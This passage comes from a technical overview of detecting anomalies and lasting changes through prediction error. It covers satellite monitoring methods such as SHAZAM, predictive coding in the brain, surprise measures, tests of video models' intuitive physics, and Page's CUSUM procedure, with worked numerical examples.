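Slow events are even harder to detect because little changes from one image to the next. Garske and colleagues found that RaVAEn, the rival method from the Sequoia test, could not map a drought at Lake Copeton, an Australian reservoir, because the three previous images it used did not show the lake's normal water level.

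### Reconstructing normal data

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input to a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. Training on normal data reduces the difference between the input and the reconstruction. The monitor passes each new observation through the trained network and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an event.

*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) demonstrates this with a network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. Among 10,000 new digits and one picture of a shoe, the shoe had the largest reconstruction error. *An analysis on the use of autoencoders for representation learning* (2020) applies the method to network traffic, with a code of only two numbers. Two numbers are enough to approximately reconstruct most normal traffic, but not most anomalies. The detector found more than half of the anomalies without too many false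 alarms.

An ordinary autoencoder does not use the date, so it would reconstruct a bare hillside in July quite well if it had been trained on bare hillsides in November. The designer can supply the date as an extra input, or give the network a sequence of observations so that it has to reproduce their order as well.

### Predictive coding in the brain

The retinal circuit that Srinivasan and colleagues described predicts each point from its neighbours. *Predictive coding in the visual cortex* (Rao and Ballard, 1999) extended the idea to a hierarchy of brain areas, in which higher areas send predictions to lower ones and receive the errors back.

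Let I be the image, r the activity of the lower area and U a matrix whose columns are parts of images, such as edges. The model works as follows:

1. The higher area sends down a prediction of r, written r_td.
2. The lower area uses its current r to predict the image as Ur.
3. Error cells compute the difference between the image and this prediction, I − Ur.
4. The lower area changes r to reduce both this error and the gap between r and r_td.
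5. The gap r − r_td passes upwards, and the higher area corrects its own estimate.
6. The steps repeat until the activity settles. Over many images, small changes to U improve the predictions.

Jiang and Rao (2021), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, give the update rule for r. In the simplest case, where the predicted image is just Ur, it is

new r = r + (k/σ²)·Uᵀ(I − Ur) + (k/σ_td²)·(r_td − r) − (k/2)·g′(r)

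The constant k sets the size of each step. The variances σ² and σ_td² describe how unreliable the image and the prediction from above are, and the less reliable source has less influence. The last term represents prior assumptions about r, for example that most cells are inactive at any moment.

An example with single numbers shows how the activity r settles. Let U be 1, ignore the last term, and set both k/σ² and k/σ_td² to 0.25. The higher area predicts a greenness of 0.70, and the image shows 0.40. If r starts at 0.70, it moves to 0.625, then 0.588, then 0.569, and settles at 0.55, halfway between the prediction and the image. If the image were four times as reliable, meaning its variance was a quarter as large, r would settle at 0.46.

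The original model predicts one level of description of a still image from another, so "prediction" here doesn't mean a forecast. *PreCNet* (2020) adapts the scheme to video, with one pass down the hierarchy and one pass up for each frame.

After training on natural images, some error cells in Rao and Ballard's model behaved like real cells that respond less to a long line than to a short one. In the model, the response is weaker because the surrounding parts of a long line predict the part in the middle.

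#### What the experiments support

Recordings from animals show that unexpected events often produce stronger responses. Jiang and Rao review experiments in which rodents ran while the scene in front of them moved in step. Cells in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex responded when the scene stopped matching the running. The auditory cortex also learns to suppress its response to sounds that an animal's own movement regularly produces.

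A response to an unexpected sound is still ambiguous because it combines a prediction error with the ordinary response to that sound. It may also include a response to the absence of the expected sound. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions*, published in 2025, avoids the first problem by omitting an expected sound. Some neurons respond during the silence, so their activity can't be an ordinary response to a sound.

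Researchers disagree more about what the error signals contain. In the classical theory, the signals carry the difference between the prediction and the input. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* (2024) describes two alternatives: a general surprise signal that gives only the size of the difference, and a stronger representation of the unexpected input itself. The experimenters showed mice the same unexpected striped pattern at two places in a corridor, where the animals had learned to expect a different pattern at each place. If the signal carried the difference, the unexpected pattern should produce different responses in the two places.

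*Global context rapidly shapes sensory responses in V1*, from January 2026, supports one half of the theory but is evidence against the other. Cells in the primary visual cortex responded more strongly to a stimulus that broke a learned sequence, and the increase depended on feedback from a higher area. But a predictable stimulus did not produce a weaker response than the same stimulus in a neutral setting. The experimenters suggest that feedback amplifies unexpected signals rather than subtracting expected ones.

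The level of the prediction is also disputed. In the classical account, errors in early visual areas should concern simple features such as edges. *Feature-specific predictive processing* (Richter, Uran and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that they may instead reflect surprise about higher-level content. *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex* (2026) reports that predictability affects activity most in the upper layers of the cortex. The paper notes that this fits the theory's prediction about where errors should appear, but only at face value.

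An engineer can use the scheme without settling these disputes. A monitor only needs residuals that separate events from ordinary change, whether or not the cortex computes them the same way.

### Predicting a compressed representation

Forecasting every pixel of an image wastes effort on details that hardly matter. Hup, Merkofer and colleagues (2024), in *Anomalous Change Point Detection Using Probabilistic Predictive Coding*, forecast a compressed version instead. Their method has four parts:

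- An **encoder** turns each observation x into a short list of numbers z.
- A **sequence model** summarises the recent values of z.
- A **forecasting network** uses this summary to predict the next z and a standard deviation for each number in it.
- A **decoder** rebuilds x from z during training.

Without the decoder, the network could reach a perfect score by giving every observation the same code and always predicting that code. Having to rebuild x prevents this. Hup and colleagues discard the decoder after training.

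The monitor encodes the new observation and compares the result with the forecast, scaling each difference by its predicted uncertainty. It converts the total into a *probability of conformance*, the chance that an ordinary observation would lie further from the forecast than this one. The method draws more on Contrastive Predictive Coding, a technique for learning representations, than on Rao and Ballard. It makes one forecast for each future step and has no hierarchy in which activity settles.

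In a simple test, the true standard deviation was 1, 2 or 3 depending on the previous value. Over 100 training runs the method estimated 1.07, 1.84 and 3.11 on average. Hup and colleagues then trained it on a million artificial waves of steady frequency and tested it on waves whose frequency sometimes jumped. It detected 95.9% of the jumps, and 99.3% of its alarms were correct.

Their second test used pairs of handwritten digits. The method learned from pairs that went up by one, such as 3 and 4, and had to flag all others. It caught 98.2% of the wrong pairs but also flagged 39% of the correct ones. The F1 score was still 0.969 because nine in ten pairs were wrong, a proportion that would be rare in real monitoring. Hup and colleagues also used the method to find distorted measurements in brain scans. They acknowledge that they did not compare it with other methods on a shared benchmark.

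### Generating the expected image for any date

SHAZAM, the satellite monitor that Garske and colleagues built, combines the date-based prediction of a seasonal curve with a neural network that handles whole images. It works like this:

1. It takes the median of the training images as a reference picture and cuts it into patches of 32 by 32 pixels.
2. It converts the day of the year, t, into sin(2πt/365) and cos(2πt/365), which places 31 December next to 1 January.
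3. A network learns to turn each reference patch, together with its position and the date, into the patch that the satellite recorded on that date.
4. When a new image arrives, the network generates the expected image for the same day.
5. A similarity index called SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two images in small windows. The surprise score is (1 − SSIM)/2, which is 0 for identical images.

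The network can generate images for dates missing from the training data, so it can handle irregular gaps. A separate map of the differences shows where the hazard is within the region.

The threshold for day t is

τ(t) = m(t) + 1.64 · s(t)

Here m(t) is a yearly wave fitted to the scores of the training images, and s(t) is another wave fitted to their monthly standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, about 5% of ordinary images exceed the threshold.

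Treating the date as a cycle helped most where the seasons are strongest. When Garske and colleagues replaced the sine and cosine with a plain day number, the F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.49 in Sequoia National Park but rose slightly at Lake Copeton and Lismore.

The table gives F1 scores for the four regions. "Best rival" is the better of RaVAEn and another image-generating network. The last column is not in the original study and is calculated from the share of test images that contain events.

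| Region | Events | Training images | Test images with events | Coin toss | Best rival | SHAZAM | Alarm on every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, US | Wildfire, unusual snow | 186 | 187 of 250 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Gran Chaco, South America | Deforestation | 56 | 108 of 110 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Lake Copeton, Australia | Algal blooms, drought | 78 | 56 of 61 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
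| Lismore, Australia | Floods | 83 | 24 of 105 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Garske and colleagues report that SHAZAM improves F1 by 0.066 to 0.234 over existing methods. These figures are its margins over a coin toss, which did better than the existing methods because their alarm thresholds were too high. SHAZAM's margins over the best existing method are larger, about 0.39 to 0.53. But in three of the regions, most test images contained events, and raising an alarm on every image would have scored higher than SHAZAM. Only the Lismore test set resembles a place where events are the exception.

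For the comparison with COLD, the team switched off COLD's wait for confirming images, averaged its input over blocks of 64 pixels, and compared only how well each method ranked images across all possible thresholds. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, SHAZAM scored 0.76 to COLD's 0.72 in Sequoia, and the two were nearly equal in Gran Chaco and Lismore. So SHAZAM's main advantage over COLD and BFAST is that it can raise an alarm sooner, on the first image, though this also means a single odd image can cause a false alarm.

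### Too weak or too flexible

Suppose the forester fits only a flat average of 0.525 to the second hillside. If the threshold is still based on a typical error of 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm every normal July, when greenness is 3.5 typical errors above the average. Recalculating the typical error from the flat model's residuals gives about 0.13. This stops the July alarms, but the monitor then misses the real event, because a reading of 0.40 is only about one typical error below the average.

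Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the number of coefficients in COLD. Increasing the number from four to six and then to eight reduced missed disturbances, while false reports stayed about the same. They used a fitting method that shrinks unnecessary coefficients, and cautioned that ordinary least squares might give a different result.

A curve can also be too flexible for its data. A curve with eight coefficients can pass exactly through eight well-spaced images, leaving no residuals for estimating its typical error. *Adaptive Detection of Diverse Forest Disturbances Using Sparse Landsat Time Series* warns of this problem in cloudy tropical and subtropical regions, where clear images are rare. The curve may follow noise, and the estimate of its typical error may be wrong, which makes the threshold unreliable in methods such as COLD and BFAST.

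Reconstruction is also difficult because the network receives the observation it is supposed to judge. If it learns to copy its input, it reproduces events as accurately as everything else. *Capacity-equilibrium reconstruction for multi-class anomaly detection in image-based inspection* (2026) describes this trade-off in networks that look for defects in images. A deeper decoder reconstructs normal patches better but also copies the abnormal ones. A weaker decoder copies fewer defects, but it can fit normal patches so badly that their scores are indistinguishable from those of abnormal patches. The paper proposes preventing each patch from using information from its immediate neighbours, which makes copying harder, and adding a separate route to improve the reconstruction of normal patches.

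An autoencoder with a narrow code can also reconstruct anomalies well. If normal data consists of pairs such as (0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6), in which the second number is always twice the first, an autoencoder can store the first number and double it to recover the second. It then reconstructs (100, 200) perfectly, although no normal observation is near it. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that this kind of failure can leave anomalies undetected, and recommends searching for anomalies that a trained network reconstructs well.

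Rao and Ballard's model has the same weakness in principle, since it adjusts r after receiving the image. If the parts in U can be combined into a picture of the event, much of the error disappears as r settles. A seasonal curve and SHAZAM's network predict without the new observation, so they can't copy it. Probabilistic Predictive Coding also forecasts without it, but if its encoder discards whatever distinguishes a felled wood from a standing one, both have the same code and the monitor cannot detect the difference.

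### How much ordinary data each method needs

| Method | What the normal-operation set has to contain |
|---|---|
| COLD | At least 12 clear images over at least a year, with no gap of a year or more; 24 images for the full eight-coefficient curve |
| BFAST for new images | More than two years of stable history, or 46 images at 23 a year |
| SHAZAM | At least two years without major hazards, with little cloud |
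| Video forecaster | Long runs of closely and evenly spaced frames |
| Autoencoder | Examples of every ordinary state, in any order |
| Probabilistic Predictive Coding | Sequences in which earlier observations help predict later ones |

These minimums are enough to fit a model, but not to cover every kind of ordinary year. Two years of data include only two Julys, and both might be wet. Garske and colleagues note that SHAZAM does not capture slower weather patterns such as El Niño, so a normal dry year could look like an event.

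Fang and Azizpour (2025), in *Leveraging Satellite Image Time Series for Accurate Extreme Event Detection*, train a network to compare the latest image with several earlier ones and learn from labelled disasters which differences to ignore. This requires examples of the events instead of a long, clean history.

A longer history covers more kinds of year, but it is also more likely to include an event that nobody noticed. Verbesselt and colleagues therefore use a program that works backwards from the newest image in the history and keeps images until a single seasonal curve no longer fits. In part of Somalia it kept only the most recent years, probably because the rains had failed in early 2008.

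## Turning prediction errors into a measure of surprise

A fitted model gives a residual for every new observation, but a large residual doesn't necessarily mean that something has happened, because some quantities are always hard to predict. Suppose a water company has flow sensors on two pipes. Forecasts are typically off by about 1 litre per second for the pipe in a quiet street, and by about 10 for the pipe beside a pumping station. One morning both forecasts are off by 5. That is five times the typical error in the quiet street, but smaller than most ordinary errors beside the pumping station.

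No single limit on the raw error works for both pipes. A limit of 5 would set off alarms at the pumping station all day. A limit of 30 would prevent nearly all of those alarms, but an error 25 times the typical size in the quiet street would not set one off.

### The noisy television

Researchers who build curious agents ran into the same difficulty. In some tasks an agent rarely earns a reward, so designers give it a bonus for exploring. A simple bonus is the agent's prediction error, which should lead it to places it hasn't learned about yet. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) describes how this goes wrong when an agent watches leaves in a breeze. The agent's model can't predict how each leaf will move, so the error and the bonus stay high, even though the leaves are irrelevant to what the agent does.

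*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the problem in a maze with a television that the agent could control. An agent with such a device can keep collecting the bonus without making any progress. This became known as the "noisy-television problem". *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and its first remedy, rewarding only errors that shrink over time, to Schmidhuber's work in 1991.

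*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes the failure to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little data, so it falls as the model learns. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness, such as sensor noise, and more data can't remove it.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured the effect of confusing them. Their agent moves around a grid of 900 cells, each of which displays 200 black or white pixels. Cells in one half of the grid show the same pattern on every visit, while cells in the other half show a new random pattern each time. The best forecast for a random cell is 0.5 for every pixel, which gives an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07, however long the model trains. After 35,000 steps, they tested the agent's model on the learnable half.

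| Bonus for exploring | Final error on the learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error minus a learned noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 |

The agent with the raw-error bonus soon spent all its time among the random cells. It learned so little about the other half that forecasting 0.5 for every pixel would have done as well. The best realistic bonus relied on a second network, the critic, which learned how much error usually remains in each cell. Learning to estimate this error can be much easier than learning to predict the cells themselves. The critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true value by step 400, long before the main model had learned the patterns.

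A monitor has to divide each error by the usual spread of errors at that source, because noisy sources have larger errors on average and also vary more around that average. The standard deviation is 1 in the quiet street and 10 at the pumping station, so if errors follow a normal curve, their average size is about 0.8 in the street and 8 at the station. Subtracting these averages would rank an error of 20 at the station (12 above average) as more surprising than an error of 5 in the street (4.2 above average). Dividing by the standard deviation reverses the ranking, because the error of 20 is two standard deviations from the forecast and the error of 5 is five.

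### Standardised error and log-probability

The *standardised error* is the score that came to −7 for the felled hillside:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the observation, μ the prediction and σ the standard deviation of the errors. An error of 5 gives z = 5 in the quiet street and z = 0.5 at the pumping station. If errors are normally distributed, an ordinary reading is at least 5 standard deviations from the prediction about once in 1.7 million times, and at least 0.5 away 62% of the time. Real errors are often extreme more frequently than a normal distribution implies, so these figures can greatly understate how often large errors occur when nothing is wrong. A conformal p-value avoids assuming a normal distribution by ranking a new score among scores from ordinary data.

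The *negative log-probability*, −log p(x), also works for observations that nobody can subtract, such as which employee opened a file. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, call it Shannon surprise and list it among 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. With logarithms to base 2, an event with a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. For a measurement that follows a normal curve, with natural logarithms, the score is

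−ln p(x) = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term is half the square of z. The first depends only on the spread, so an observation gets a higher score merely for being hard to predict:

| Observation | Squared error | Standardised error | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street, error of 5 | 25 | 5 | 13.4 |
| Quiet street, error of 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Pumping station, error of 5 | 25 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
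| Pumping station, perfect forecast | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |

When surprise is measured by log-probability, a perfect forecast at the pumping station is more surprising than an error of two standard deviations in the quiet street. If a single threshold for both pipes is set at three standard deviations for the quiet street, or 5.4 on the log scale, it is only 2.1 standard deviations for the pumping station, which would have about thirteen times as many false alarms as the street. The score also depends on the units, because p(x) is a density. Switching from litres to millilitres adds 6.9 to every score.

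Modirshanechi and colleagues show that squared error and log-probability put observations in the same order when every forecast has the same spread. Burda and colleagues assume equal spread when they use squared error to measure surprise, but the noisy television violates this assumption.

In *Temporal Anomaly Detection* (2019), Gutflaish, Kontorovich and colleagues correct the log-probability directly. They monitor which of several thousand users open which of several thousand database tables each hour. Fitting a separate model for each kind of hour would take too much data, so they fit one model for all hours, even though it describes nights and weekends badly. A regression then predicts the log-probability from the time of day, the day of the week and similar features. The surprise score is the difference between the predicted and actual log-probability.

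For the two pipes, subtracting the expected score leaves (z² − 1)/2. An error of 5 then scores 12 in the quiet street and −0.4 at the pumping station, so the spread no longer inflates the score. Gutflaish and colleagues ignore the sign of the gap, so an hour can also be anomalous for being too predictable. They reason that activity with less noise than usual may also indicate a fault. Their correction still leaves more false alarms in hours when the log-probability varies more. SHAZAM's seasonal threshold allows for that variation because it includes a spread as well as an average.

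### Several measurements at once

Suppose two thermometers hang side by side. Each has a typical error of 1 degree, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 because both respond to the same draughts. If both read 2 degrees too high, the room is probably a little warm. If one reads 2 degrees too high and the other 2 degrees too low, one of them is probably broken, even though the individual standardised errors have size 2 in both cases.

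The *Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation into account:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x and μ are lists of numbers and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each error varies and how the errors vary together. For two measurements with standardised errors a and b and correlation ρ, this becomes

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

When both thermometers read 2 too high, D² is 0.8/0.19 and D is about 2.1. When they disagree, D² is 15.2/0.19 and D is about 8.9. With a single measurement, D is the absolute value of z.

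The same formula can score the thousands of numbers in a language model's internal activations, but the threshold has to grow with the number of measurements. For n measurements, the average of D² in ordinary operation is n. With 100 measurements, a typical distance is about 10, so a threshold of 3 would flag nearly everything.

### Bayesian surprise

A log-probability measures how unlikely an observation was. *Bayesian surprise* measures how much the observation changes the model's beliefs, meaning the probabilities it assigns to different explanations θ of the data:

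S = Σ_θ P(θ) · log [P(θ) / P(θ given x)]

Suppose a bag holds one coin, which is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 80% of the time or one that does so 20% of the time. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50%, so heads has a Shannon surprise of 1 bit. It also raises the probability of the heads-heavy coin from 0.5 to 0.8, and the Bayesian surprise is

0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.2) = 0.32 bits

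When an observer already knows that a coin is fair, a toss of heads has a Shannon surprise of 1 bit. Its Bayesian surprise is zero because the observer learns nothing about the coin from the toss.

The noisy television is an extreme case of this disagreement. Once a model has learned that all 200 pixels are random, every picture has a Shannon surprise of 200 bits and a Bayesian surprise of zero. This makes Bayesian surprise attractive for a curious agent, but less suited to a monitor. Suppose a model has 10,000 days of records containing ten fires. Another fire has a Shannon surprise of about 10 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is less than 0.1 bits because it barely changes the estimated rate of fires, even though people would still want to know about it. Bayesian surprise also doesn't apply to a model whose parameters stay fixed after training, because the model has no beliefs to update.

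### A radar model that predicts its own error

The examples so far assume a known σ. In satellite images, σ differs from pixel to pixel, since a ploughed field changes more than a car park. Hardiman-Mostow, Marshak and Handwerger (2025), in *Deep Self-Supervised Disturbance Mapping*, trained a network to predict σ. They used Sentinel-1 radar satellite images, which NASA's OPERA project publishes for nearly all land, corrected for terrain and with pixels 30 metres across.

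The monitor works as follows:

1. The network receives between 2 and 10 earlier images of a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. Each image has two channels, which record differently polarised radar echoes.
2. For every pixel and channel, the network predicts the next value μ and its standard deviation σ.
3. When the new image arrives, the monitor computes |x − μ|/σ for each channel and keeps the larger of the two.
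4. It marks the pixel as disturbed if this score exceeds a threshold.

Training needs no labelled disasters. The network learned from 2.5 million image sequences by minimising −ln p of the image that came next, which penalises a σ that is either too small or too large. If the errors have a true standard deviation of 10, predicting 10 gives an average penalty of 3.7. Predicting 1 gives 50.9 because the squared errors are large relative to σ², and predicting 100 gives 5.5 because the penalty also includes a term that grows with σ.

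Hardiman-Mostow and colleagues tested one trained model on three disasters from 2024. For each, they scored the last image before the disaster and one taken after it began. Any pixel flagged in the earlier image counted as a false alarm. They compared the model with an older type of network that predicts the same two quantities, and with the log ratio, a decades-old method. The log ratio compares the new echo with the median of the earlier ones, without accounting for how much each pixel usually varies. The figures below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise performance over all thresholds and equal 1 for a perfect detector.

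| Disaster | New model | Older network | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landslide, Papua New Guinea | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Wildfires, Chile | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Floods, Bangladesh | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Both networks did far better than the log ratio on the landslide and clearly better on the fires, but on the floods the log ratio did about as well as the older network. The networks also forecast μ better, and the study did not test those forecasts without σ, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from predicting the spread.

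The scores transferred fairly well between places. The best thresholds were between 4 and 7 standard deviations, and a threshold of 5 gave an F1 score of about 0.6 for all three disasters. Such a high threshold makes sense because the images have so many pixels. The Chilean scene has about 1.65 million, so even with perfect forecasts and normally distributed errors, a threshold of 3 would flag nearly 9,000 undisturbed pixels. Three large, sudden disasters are a small test, and Hardiman-Mostow and colleagues say that the threshold needs checking on more events.

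### Video models and impossible events

Developmental psychologists test what infants know about physics by showing them two similar scenes, one of them impossible, and timing how long they look at each. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapts this test for V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. V-JEPA converts video into a compressed representation and learns to predict the representation of hidden parts. The researchers show it the start of a clip and measure surprise as the distance between the predicted and actual representations of what follows. This distance is a raw error, since V-JEPA does not also predict a spread to divide it by.

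In each pair of clips, the one with the higher error counted as the model's choice of the impossible one. V-JEPA was right for 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give 50% on each. A model that predicts pixels did only slightly better than untrained networks. For each model and each physical property, the researchers chose the number of preceding frames that gave the best score, so these are best-case results. In a closer analysis, a smaller V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

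The advantage disappeared on IntPhys2, a harder benchmark with moving cameras and more natural lighting. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tested three V-JEPA models and one pixel-predicting model on it, and their accuracies ranged from 50% to 54%. People score about 96%. In the pairs Su and colleagues examined, the error rose and fell in nearly the same way in the possible and impossible clips, so small amounts of noise could decide which clip had the higher average error.

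*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, November 2026) separates physical plausibility from motion. In its simulated clips, a ball falls towards a platform that is either solid or has a gap, then either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling. Stopping is normal on the solid platform and impossible over the gap, and the reverse is true for falling. If the error measures physical surprise, it should be higher when the ball falls through the solid platform or stops over the gap.

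The researchers tested V-JEPA2-G, a newer model, on 256 versions of this scene. The error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether or not anything supported it. They also chose the best single threshold on 24 other versions and applied it unchanged. The table shows the share of clips this threshold flagged as impossible.

| Platform | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | 100% (possible) | 54% (impossible) |
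| With a gap | 99% (impossible) | 38% (possible) |

The threshold mostly detects stopping. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips. Its balanced accuracy, which weights possible and impossible clips equally, was 53.9%, the average of 80.7% over the gap and 27.1% on the solid platform. The platform result is much worse than guessing.

Further tests on a smaller version, V-JEPA2-L, showed that other irrelevant features affect the error. When Hristov and colleagues replaced short stretches of real video with a single repeated frame, the error usually went up, even though nothing moved during those stretches. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error slightly.

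These results come from one family of simulated scenes, so they don't invalidate the 98% on IntPhys. V-JEPA2-G may still have learned some physics, since a simple classifier applied to its internal representation could tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys2 about 58% of the time. The prediction error is an unreliable way to extract that information.

### Matched clips and single streams

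Picking the impossible clip from a matched pair is much easier than judging a single clip on its own. Suppose a possible clip of an empty room gives a prediction error of 0.30 and an impossible one gives 0.32, while a similar pair from a crowded street gives 0.50 and 0.52. Choosing the clip with the higher error identifies the impossible one in both pairs. But a threshold of 0.31 also flags the possible street clip, and a threshold of 0.51 misses the impossible room clip. As more scenes are added, the accuracy of any single threshold can fall closer to chance, even if every paired comparison is still correct.

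A security camera provides no matching clip without the event, so the monitor has to estimate what the error would have been if nothing had gone wrong, as Gutflaish and colleagues do for each hour and the radar model does for each pixel. Garrido and colleagues found that the highest error in a video worked better than the average for judging single videos, presumably because averaging dilutes a brief event. But the highest error in an hour of ordinary video will usually exceed the highest in four seconds, so a threshold set on short clips would cause too many false alarms on a continuous stream.

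Matching the scenes cannot remove every confusion, because the clips can still differ in motion. In the falling-ball test, the possible and impossible clips on each platform began with identical frames but then moved differently. A randomly chosen impossible clip had a higher error than a randomly chosen possible one 88% of the time over the gap, but only 8% of the time on the solid platform.

### Checks before calling an error surprise

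These studies suggest several checks for anyone who wants to use prediction error as a measure of surprise:

- Compare the predicted spread with the actual errors on ordinary data kept out of training, separately for each sensor, hour or type of scene. If the spread is right and the errors follow a normal curve, about 0.3% of standardised errors will be larger than 3.
- Change something harmless and see whether the score moves. In a simulated block-pushing task, Hristov and colleagues gave a model called DINO-WM the wrong action, which raised its error by 0.003, as it should. Changing the colours raised it by 0.050.
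- Replace the observations with a still frame. If the error stays high, the score may reflect how hard the scene is to represent and have little to do with what happens in it.
- Test events alongside ordinary changes that look the same, such as a ball that stops because something is holding it up.
- Run an untrained network and a simple method on the same test. Untrained networks averaged 58% in GRASP's test of whether objects need support, so a score of 60% there would mean very little.
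- Set the threshold on separate data, apply it unchanged in new conditions, and report false alarms and misses for each condition, since an average can hide a setting in which every ordinary clip sets off an alarm.

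## Deciding that a lasting change has begun

Suppose loggers thin the wood and lower its greenness by 0.02. Later images then average only one standard deviation below the forecast. An undisturbed wood produces a reading at least that low about once in six images, so no single image is convincing. Nine such images together are much stronger evidence, because the average of nine readings has a standard deviation of only 0.02/√9, or about 0.0067. An average shortfall of 0.02 is therefore three standard deviations.

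But the forester doesn't know when the thinning began, or therefore which images to average. An average over the whole record includes years of healthy forest. Requiring several flagged images in a row, as Seint and colleagues tried, discards evidence, because a score just below the threshold counts the same as a score of zero. The methods in this section instead keep a running total of the evidence and allow for an unknown starting date.

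### Page's cumulative sum

E. S. Page proposed the best-known method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. It requires a probability density f₀ for readings in ordinary operation and another, f₁, for readings after the change. The evidence for a change from a reading x is the log-likelihood ratio, log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is positive if the reading is more probable after the change than before it.

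Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, derive CUSUM from the behaviour of this ratio. Its average is negative before the change and positive afterwards. The sum of all the ratios so far, S_t, therefore tends to fall until the change and rise after it, and its lowest point is an estimate of when the change began. The evidence for a change is the height of the sum above that lowest point:

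W_t = S_t − min(S₀, S₁, …, S_t)

Whenever the sum reaches a new low, W_t returns to zero. The monitor can therefore update W_t without storing the history:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + log f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t)), starting from W₀ = 0

It raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold h.

For the hillside, let x be the number of standard deviations by which greenness falls short of the forecast. If x follows a normal curve with mean 0 before the thinning and mean 1 after it, the log-likelihood ratio is

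x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 0.5

A shortfall of more than half a standard deviation adds to the evidence, and anything less reduces it. In this invented example, the loggers arrive just before image 5 and h is 5.07.

| Image | Shortfall x | x − 0.5 | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
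| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 4.1 |
| 11 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |

The monitor raises the alarm at image 11, the seventh taken after the loggers arrived, although no single shortfall reached three standard deviations. W was last zero at image 2, so the monitor would date the start of the change to image 3, two images too early.

### False alarms against delay

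The *average run length* is the mean number of steps before a false alarm when nothing changes. The *detection delay* is the time from a change to the alarm it triggers. Raising h lengthens both. An average run length of 1,000 steps is about 83 years for monthly images of one hillside, but less than 17 minutes for a sensor read every second.

The delay also depends on when the change happens, because the alarm comes sooner if W is already high by chance. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Gary Lorden's work, credits Lorden with the first theory of the worst case, published in 1971. Among all rules whose average run length meets a chosen minimum, Lorden looked for the one with the shortest average delay under the least favourable change time and earlier readings. Lorden showed that CUSUM is close to the best possible when false alarms are rare, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is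 exactly the best. Both results assume independent readings and the correct f₀ and f₁.

*Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) gives run lengths and delays for normally distributed readings. For a shift of one standard deviation, a threshold of 5.07 gives an average run length of 1,000 steps and a worst-case average delay of 10.25. A designer who can't do this calculation can set the threshold h to ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, which guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000. This choice is cautious, since interpolating between the paper's results gives an actual run length of about 6,300 steps and a delay of about 14.

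A rule that flags any single reading more than three standard deviations from the forecast takes about 44 steps to detect the same shift and gives a false alarm about every 370 steps. Raising its threshold to about 3.78 standard deviations would match CUSUM's 6,300 steps between false alarms, but detecting the shift would then take about 360 steps. A version that flagged only shortfalls, as this CUSUM does, would still take about 215 steps at the same false-alarm rate.

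The advantage disappears for large shifts. The next table gives figures from JMP, a maker of statistics software, for the three-standard-deviation rule and for CUSUM with k = 0.5 (the amount subtracted from each reading) and h = 5. Both detect shifts in either direction.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Steps to an alarm, single readings | Steps to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
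| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
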